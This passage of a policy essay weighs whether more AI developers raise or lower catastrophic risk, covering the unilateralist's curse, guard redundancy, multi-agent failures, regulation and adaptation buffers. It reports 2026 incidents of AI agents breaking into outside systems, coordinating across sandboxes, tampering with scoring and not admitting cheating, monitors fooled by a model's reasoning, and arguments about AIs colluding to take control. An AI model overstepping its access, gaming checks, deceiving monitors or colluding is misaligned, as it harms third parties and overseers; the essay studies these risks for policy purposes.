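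Real developers fall somewhere in between, because they train their models in similar ways. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these methods are sound and nobody causes a catastrophe. There is a 10% chance that they have a serious flaw, in which case each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%.

| Developers | Independent failures | Possible flaw in shared methods |
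|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |

With a shared flaw, the total risk for one year cannot rise above 10%, and the first ten developers account for most of the increase. Researchers have found such overlapping failures in programming and trading experiments, which weakens the objection somewhat. But the overlap also makes other systems less useful for catching one that goes wrong.

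In Bostrom's urn metaphor, each additional developer is another person drawing balls. By the formula, the risk is lower with one developer than with ten and lowest with none, so on its own the formula is a stronger argument for a ban than for a monopoly.

### The most optimistic developer decides

In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any member of a group can act without the others' consent.

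In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an initiative and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the initiative is harmful, the most optimistic person decides the outcome, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%.

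The same people would decide well as a committee, because the average of many independent estimates tends to be accurate. They do badly only because each can act alone. The curse doesn't depend on greed, since everyone in the model cares only about the common good. AI companies also want to make money, which presumably makes them more willing to go ahead. The curse is worst for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing an AI model's weights. When twenty developers each have a model that would do more harm than good in public hands, nineteen achieve nothing by holding back if the twentieth publishes.

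Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before deciding, or vote and respect the result. Someone who cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person alone should act on any positive estimate, but each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate of at least 1. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year. National laws can serve the same purpose within a country, but the country with the most favorable view of an initiative may still allow it.

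The unilateralist's curse can also defeat a ban. When an agreement needs everyone's consent, the party most pessimistic about it can block it. If twenty governments each have an independent 5% chance of rejecting a good treaty, the chance that at least one rejects it is 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such people. The objection is good where society can keep what works and abandon what doesn't, but it has little force where a mistake would be permanent, because the successes of other mavericks cannot make up for an extinction.

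### When the guards become the danger

People who favour diversity may answer that the extra AI systems will also watch for trouble, but research on nuclear security suggests that adding watchers may make a system less secure. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan objected, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), that this might reduce security. A guard may be working for the terrorists, guards may pay less attention because they expect colleagues to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures that the guards themselves introduce.

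Suppose outsiders try to rob a site in one year out of ten. Each guard has a 50% chance of missing them, independently of the others, and a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a thief.

| Guards | Outsiders succeed | A guard steals | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | Almost never | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Five guards are about the right number. The first few greatly reduce the danger from outsiders, but each guard after that mostly adds another possible thief.

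An AI that protects people from other AIs may misuse its access to the systems it protects, or an attacker may hijack it, as happened to one of Binance's tools. The right number of defensive AIs depends on how often they go wrong, which nobody has measured well. If a shared flaw in their training makes them all miss the same attack, adding more of them increases risk and provides very little extra protection.

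### Failures between systems

More developers also mean more interactions between systems that nobody has tested together. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals and by how people intend the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may conflict, even if each faithfully serves its owner, because the owners' interests differ. Agents that are meant to compete may collude, and the report gives pricing algorithms in the German petrol market as an example.

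In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to drive by different rules. When an emergency vehicle approached, one pulled over to the right, as is the convention in America, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

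Here diversity caused the failure, but a law requiring everyone to use the same side of the road would fix it. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as agents get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion. More capable agents could make these worse, because an agent that is good at pursuing its own goal may also be good at harming others or fixing prices.

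Some dangers come from combinations of systems. Agents that react to one another can set off a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A malicious user might also divide a harmful job among several models, so that none of them does anything it would refuse. Developers who test only their own models would miss both problems. But Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of having many systems, so it cannot show that many are riskier than few overall. A single company could also cause most of these failures if it ran millions of agents for customers with opposing interests.

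### What the incidents of 2026 show

Agents from at least four developers got into real outside systems during tests or evaluations in 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved the largest number. METR investigated it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in unsanctioned coordination, although each was running in its own sandbox.

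Anthropic then found four incidents of its own, each involving a different Claude model. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

These incidents show that things can go wrong in several places. They happened in separate companies' tests at different times, so stopping one company's tests would not have prevented the incidents at the others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

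They also suggest that developers fail in similar ways. In the cases with published investigations, agents were working on a hacking exercise and pursued it well beyond what their developers had intended. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online in the same British evaluation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested also cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

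The incidents may resemble each other partly because companies searched the records of their hacking tests most closely. But Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, many from other kinds of work, and found nothing else as serious. The common cause may therefore lie in the tests as well as in the models. One outside partner had built all four tests that went wrong at Anthropic, and TechSpot attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If each company assumed that the other had closed the connection, they resembled Sagan's inattentive guards.

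The evidence suggests that models from different developers fail in similar ways but on separate occasions. The similarity may make them poor at policing one another, and because the failures happen separately, each developer still adds opportunities for harm.

However, the incidents don't show that risk rises in proportion to the number of companies. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs, and TechSpot reports that six led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. If ten companies with the same rate had split those runs, the expected number of break-ins would still have been six. The number of companies matters more when the danger comes from training a new model, because ten companies that each train their own take that risk ten times. The incidents also provide little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, and none of them came close to causing one.

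### The weakest member

The formula assumes that all developers are equally safe, but they differ a great deal. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

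OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the models that cheated most often.

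Suppose someone ran each of the six models with a stated cheating rate once, and their chances of cheating were independent. The chance that at least one cheated would be 85%, or 16% without Grok and Gemini Flash. When one failure is enough to cause harm, nearly all the risk can come from the worst few members of a group, and removing them helps far more than cutting the number of developers at random. Google made both one of the better models and the worst, so a rule that limited the market to three large companies could still have let Gemini Flash in.

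A model that deletes a colleague's file is a long way from causing a catastrophe. The usual reason for concern is the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA cites research published by Anthropic in August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But the danger also depends on capability, so a model that often cheats but cannot do much may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that rarely cheats.

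The weakest model matters even more for misuse, because criminals can choose which model to use. Gray Swan also tests how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A criminal who can use either will prefer Neon if the two are equally helpful. Another well-protected model therefore adds very little risk of misuse, while a capable model with poor safeguards makes the others' precautions much less useful.

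### Would different AIs check one another?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that even untrustworthy AIs can make one another safe. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes splitting large tasks up instead of giving them to one powerful agent. Several AI models would propose competing plans and criticise each other's. People, advised by other AIs, would choose a plan. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitored those agents and reported to people.

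The obvious worry is that the AIs would secretly cooperate. Drexler answers that collusion is easy only under certain conditions. It helps if the AIs are few and similar, if they can talk freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and if the plot can succeed without everyone's help. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, restricting communication between them, and ensuring that any single critic can expose the plot. Companies may do much of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

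Suppose a plot needs all 20 AIs to take part, and each has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is only 12%. If they all have the same inclinations, it is 90%. Adding independent AIs to such an arrangement makes people safer, because a single refusal stops the plot.

Replying to Drexler's argument in an online discussion, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that people could keep such AIs from cooperating. He expects that 20 entities much smarter than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they would all benefit. Even AIs with very different goals could agree to take control from humanity and divide what they gained. They might not need to talk either, because each could predict how the others would reason. People could not predict the AIs' reasoning this way, so they would be left out of the agreement. *Cooperation with and between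 AGIs* (2022) suggests that AIs may also be able to exchange complex ideas directly instead of reducing them to words.

One reply is that AIs could have an incentive to betray each other. If 20 AIs seized power and drew lots for it, each would have a 5% chance of winning, and any that people caught lying might be shut down. An AI could do better by informing on the rest, provided people promised it something worth more than that 5% chance. But it might not believe them, and people might have nothing to offer that compares with a small chance of controlling everything.

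Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. OpenAI's agents coordinated despite being in separate sandboxes, so keeping AIs apart is harder than it sounds. But these agents came from one developer, and Drexler accepts that copies of a model may act together and that designers should sometimes treat them as a single source of information. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, each model worked alone.

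In follow-up experiments, Anthropic tested whether AI monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning that the surroundings were only a simulation, so the check would have failed without any plot. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of evidence without the earlier reasoning, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. For this purpose, giving the same model different information worked better than letting a monitor read the whole argument. That fits Drexler's advice to control what each AI knows, though the models were far from superintelligent.

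The disagreement is partly about timing. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what those AIs could do to prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to design and test defences before the stronger ones arrive. His argument therefore depends on the head start that Buterin hopes for and Kokotajlo doubts. It also depends on every developer of a sufficiently powerful AI using a similar arrangement, because one developer who built an unrestrained agent could bypass everyone else's checks.

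### Whether more developers make each failure less likely or less harmful

The formula holds *p* constant however many developers there are, but developers can learn from one another's mistakes. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other companies to do similar reviews. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

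Learning of this kind would have to be very effective to cancel out the added risk. Each of ten developers would need to be about ten times as safe as a lone developer, and Anthropic's improvement in the simulation was less than threefold. Competition could also raise *p* if companies rush to release models before their rivals. A monopoly could take more time, though it would have no competitors to learn from and perhaps less reason to admit mistakes.

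Another reply is that each failure might do less harm. According to *Resilience via fragmented power*, even a malevolent AI is not a problem if it has little power. This is right when power comes from controlling a share of something. An AI that runs a tenth of a country's power stations can black out fewer homes than one that runs them all. But knowledge isn't divided up when more companies have it. If ten companies each have a model that can write exploits, each model can write them about as well as a monopoly's model could.

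A single developer also creates dangers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several, including corruption, permanent control by people with one set of values, and an attack by rival countries that fear being dominated. An organisation with no competitors might also test its AI less thoroughly, so the AI could deceive it more easily. The 1% risk assigned to a lone developer may therefore be too low.

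The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if there were many, about a tenth would be aligned, and people might survive by forming alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think having many would probably be safer, unless the AIs fought one another for so long that people became casualties.

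The example assumes that one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity, so ten AIs give humanity a 65% chance of survival. The original objection assumes the opposite, that one misaligned AI is enough to destroy humanity. In that case, humanity survives only if all ten are aligned, which has a chance of one in ten billion. The argument therefore depends on whether the aligned AIs can stop the misaligned ones.

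### When diversity lowers the total risk

To represent this in the formula, let *s* be the chance that a failure, once it has begun, gets past everyone who might stop it and becomes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The table assumes that *p* is 1% and that a lone developer has nobody to stop its failures.

| Share of failures that others stop | 10 developers | 50 developers |
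|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Ten developers are safer than one only if the others stop more than 90% of each developer's failures. With fifty developers, the threshold rises to 98%. If learning from one another also halved *p*, each developer's chance of failure, the threshold for ten developers would fall to 80%.

How many failures they can stop depends on how the capabilities of their AIs compare. *"Redundant" AI alignment* models a group of AIs that try to shut down a rogue AI. If the group cannot combine their abilities, only the strongest AI matters, and adding more is useless or harmful. If they cooperate perfectly, adding more almost always helps. Suppose nine AIs are each as capable as the rogue, but coordination problems leave them only three times as capable together as one of them alone. They would win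 an even contest, but they would lose if the rogue could hide until it was ready and so needed only a quarter of their combined capability, because it has a third.

The gap between the strongest AI and the rest is especially important. When the AIs in the model had fairly similar capabilities, having 200 of them almost certainly kept the chance of catastrophe to 1% or less. When their capabilities had spread far apart, as they might after a period of compounding improvements, a risk above 10% was still quite likely even with 200. The model also assumes that rogue AIs don't join forces, but Yudkowsky expects them to.

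Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that the leading AI can eliminate a rival if its attack takes less time than the rival needs to catch up and prepare a defence. A rival that is four months behind and needs two months to prepare is safe from an attack that takes seven months but not from one that takes five. A new developer can therefore reduce the danger if it is close behind the leader, but one that is a year behind may add its own risks without being able to protect anyone.

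The balance also depends on the kind of harm. When a diagnostic tool makes a mistake or a company's servers go down, the damage is usually limited to its users, so *s* is close to zero and having several suppliers is worthwhile. Defenders can often contain a cyberattack and repair the damage, so diversity may help if they get good models early and the worst models don't remain on sale. But other developers' AIs cannot recall a pathogen that spreads faster than people can respond. Each new developer whose model could help someone make such a pathogen adds almost its full *p* to the total risk, unless vaccines, clean air and controls on laboratory materials can prevent or contain an outbreak.

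## Rules that combine restriction, diversity and defence

Vaccines, air filters and software repairs take time, and dangerous abilities spread in the meantime. A restriction that would fail as a permanent ban may still be worthwhile if it holds for a few months and people use that time to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the clearest case for this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences.

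In *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the buffer starts when someone first demonstrates a capability. In the essay it can start earlier, once people can clearly see the capability coming. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

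Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner stresses that any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to match. But training the best model gets more expensive every year. A rule about the best models, such as an export control on advanced chips, can therefore focus on a few companies with enormous data centres. But a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people every year. To illustrate this, Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

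Toner therefore rejects permanent nonproliferation as a defence against misuse, but supports limited delays. People have more time to prepare if companies keep new models private for a while, or if better forecasting lets preparation start sooner. Preparation includes training staff at power and water companies, screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks.

Toner does not claim this will always be enough. The buffer might be too short, several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also does not cover an AI that tries to take control. People have long dealt with criminals who get better tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would help in that case.

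### How long people stay exposed

Suppose a capability becomes widely available *S* months after it first appears, and society needs *D* months to build an adequate defence. If *D* is larger than *S*, people are exposed for *D* − *S* months. For example, if the capability spreads in 6 months and the defence takes 15, people are exposed for 9 months.

Real defences reach people gradually, so the table also gives a weighted figure. This figure assumes that protection grows at a steady rate from nobody to everybody, and counts a month when half the people are unprotected as half a month.

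| | Widely available | Everyone protected | Exposure | Weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months | 2.7 months |
| Spread delayed by 3 months | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| Defence takes 10 months | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months | 0.8 months |
| Both | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month | 0.05 months |
| Spread delayed, but defence starts 3 months late | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months | 2.7 months |

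The delay cuts exposure by a third but weighted exposure by more than half, because it removes the months when the fewest people are protected. It achieves nothing if defenders respond by starting later. The weighted figure may overstate the benefit of both measures, since the last places to be protected are often small hospitals and water companies, where an attack could do unusually serious harm.

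Exposure grows if new capabilities appear faster than defenders can respond to them. Suppose a new one appears every 6 months and defenders can handle only one 15-month project at a time. They finish the first three projects in months 15, 30 and 45. The capabilities become widely available in months 6, 12 and 18, so the exposures last 9, 18 and 27 months. Delaying the spread of each capability by 3 months shortens every exposure by 3 months, but each is still 9 months longer than the last. To stop this growth, defenders have to work faster or in parallel, or developers have to produce new capabilities more slowly. This is a reason to slow frontier development as well as the spread of new capabilities.

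### The hacking data Moonshot left out

Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by only four to seven months, so the buffer depends partly on what their developers choose to publish. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a targeted restriction in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. The model became better at breaking into software as that training increased. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. The company removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

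Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

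The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. One company's restraint also does little while another publishes a slightly better model. An attacker could skip the retraining and use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

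Moonshot's stated principle matters more than the nine and a half points. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open developer kept to that lag, defenders could count on a three-month buffer. But the principle sets no fixed limit on capability, so it permits the release of ever more capable open models as closed models improve, even though a hospital's old computers are no better able to withstand attacks.

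Outsiders also had at most 12 days to test the model before its release became irreversible, because Moonshot offered it through its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A regulator could require a longer interval without forbidding open weights. The Chinese government may go further. Shortly before the release, it proposed rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reports. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could affect open models well beyond China.

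### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic has tried slowing down at an earlier stage. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

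Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how long some of these measures would delay dangerous milestones. The table gives their median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: 2 weeks; of nearly all white-collar work: 4 weeks |
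| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research: 2 months; of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

A single delay to pretraining has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The waiting period applies to every model, so each one starts building the next one later. The estimates for the waiting period assume that companies maintain it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, which a voluntary experiment cannot guarantee. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

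Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still barely change when the danger arrives.

Anthropic used the delay for defence. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei has also said that the delay will last longer if safety work falls short by January. This is therefore not the wasted delay in the last row of the exposure table, though how much it achieves depends on what those employees produce.

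The pause in releases keeps a new ability away from criminals, but defenders cannot prepare for an ability they do not know about. Anthropic can tell selected partners, as it did in Project Glasswing. If a company told nobody, the pause could end before the people at risk knew it had begun.

It is also uncertain whether other companies will follow. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When recruits tell a rival that they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, the rival becomes more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that the safety practices at the top remain inadequate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind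 it, although a share price can move for many reasons in a day.

### Duties to disclose, test and report

Laws in California and the European Union already require developers to share some of what they know. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test those models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find.

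| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models already on sale when the rules began have until August 2027 |
| Training that brings a model under the law | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
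| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Power to stop a model | None | The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These duties leave developers free to choose their own designs, so they do little to reduce diversity. They also deal with part of the secrecy problem. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A hospital would benefit from these summaries only if the state passed on a warning.

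Both laws have gaps. If Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are right, the EU's threshold rule covers GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, and California's covers neither, although the two models are about equally capable. The Commission can add a model below the EU's threshold by decision, but only after someone has noticed it.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers during a test if nobody was hurt. Such break-ins were the most informative warnings of 2026, and a law meant to give early notice ought to cover them.

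Amodei wants Congress to add compulsory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He also argues, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

### A minimum standard for everyone

A minimum standard requires every developer to reach some level of safety by any method, while a purity requirement prescribes the method or the kind of proof. Six models that Gray Swan tested illustrate the difference. Their cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows which models would remain under different limits on that rate, and the chance that at least one would cheat if someone ran each remaining model once and their failures were independent.

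| Rule | Models left | Companies left | Chance that at least one cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 4 | 85% |
| At most 10% | 4 | 3 | 16% |
| At most 5% | 3 | 2 | 9% |
| At most 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Mathematical proof of safety | 0 | 0 | None |

A limit of 10% removes most of the risk and keeps three competing companies. Tightening it to 1% leaves a monopoly, even though the rule prescribes no particular design. So a minimum standard preserves diversity only if several developers can meet it, and a regulator who wants both should raise the level as more of them catch up. (Where one failure could be catastrophic, the stricter limit may still be worth a monopoly.)

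A shared test can also make models more alike. If every developer trains its model to pass the same test, all the models may fail on whatever the test leaves out. The programs in the N-version experiments had all passed the same entry test, and many still made the same mistake. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into such rules. A standard that only requires a model to refuse dangerous requests on the day of its release is easy to meet but offers little protection, because users can remove the refusals. One that requires safeguards to survive determined retraining might exclude nearly every capable open model. Moonshot's approach is one of the few between these extremes, but its scores show that it has achieved little so far.

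### Several regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading the power to regulate among several bodies. One advantage is that governments can learn by comparing the results of different rules, which they could not do under a single national rule. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. In a few years, officials could check whether the shorter deadline brought earlier warnings or just hurried, useless reports.

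Developers who can choose their regulator may pick the laxest. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency.

Whether this happens depends on who chooses. A company that wants to sell in both California and Europe has to obey both sets of rules, so it tends to follow the stricter one. A company that can choose where to train its models, or which licensed tester to hire, can look for the most lenient option. Suppose there are five testers whose mistakes are independent, and each wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

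| Approval needed from | Unsafe models approved | Safe models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote gives most of the benefit of having several testers. If they all use the same methods, their mistakes will overlap and the benefit will shrink.

Who chooses and pays the testers also matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.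 Amodei's licensed testers would probably work better under these rules than if each AI company picked its own.

### When to move from permission to prohibition

A government that permits most AI can decide in advance what would make it stop doing so. One possible trigger is a capability, such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research. Another is an event, such as an agent copying itself out of its developer's control. A third is a gap between a model's dangers and the protections against them. ABC News reports that Amodei proposes halting a model's development or release if its abilities pass a set level and its safety and security have not kept up.

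Writing the trigger into law beforehand also answers part of the objection to extraordinary measures that Narayanan and Kapoor raised in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Unlike an emergency order, a ban that follows from a rule Congress has already debated does not bypass the normal process.

The trigger may come too late. A ban that takes effect only after a disaster cannot prevent that disaster, so it is useless against extinction. Even a capability test takes time to act on. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and Congress needs a year to respond, models will be able to complete tasks nearly six times as long by the time the ban begins. Congress would therefore have to set the trigger at about 17% of the dangerous level. An agency that already had the power to act within a month could set it at 86%, but a sudden jump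 in capability like the one in the spring of 2026 would be much more likely to exceed the agency's margin than Congress's.

A low trigger causes false alarms. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 5% of the safe ones. Only about 15% of the flagged models will be dangerous. A flag is therefore a reasonable basis for pausing work on a model while investigators look more closely, but a poor one for banning it permanently.

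Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgement calls about individual models, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. He would still give government the power to block models, rather than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because these can take effect without proof that a particular model is dangerous.

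The trigger also has to come at the right stage. A regulator can act after release if the model runs on a company's own servers, as the American government did with Fable 5. For an open-weight model, the last chance to act is before publication. If the danger is that a model will break out during training, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the check has to come before there is a finished model to test.
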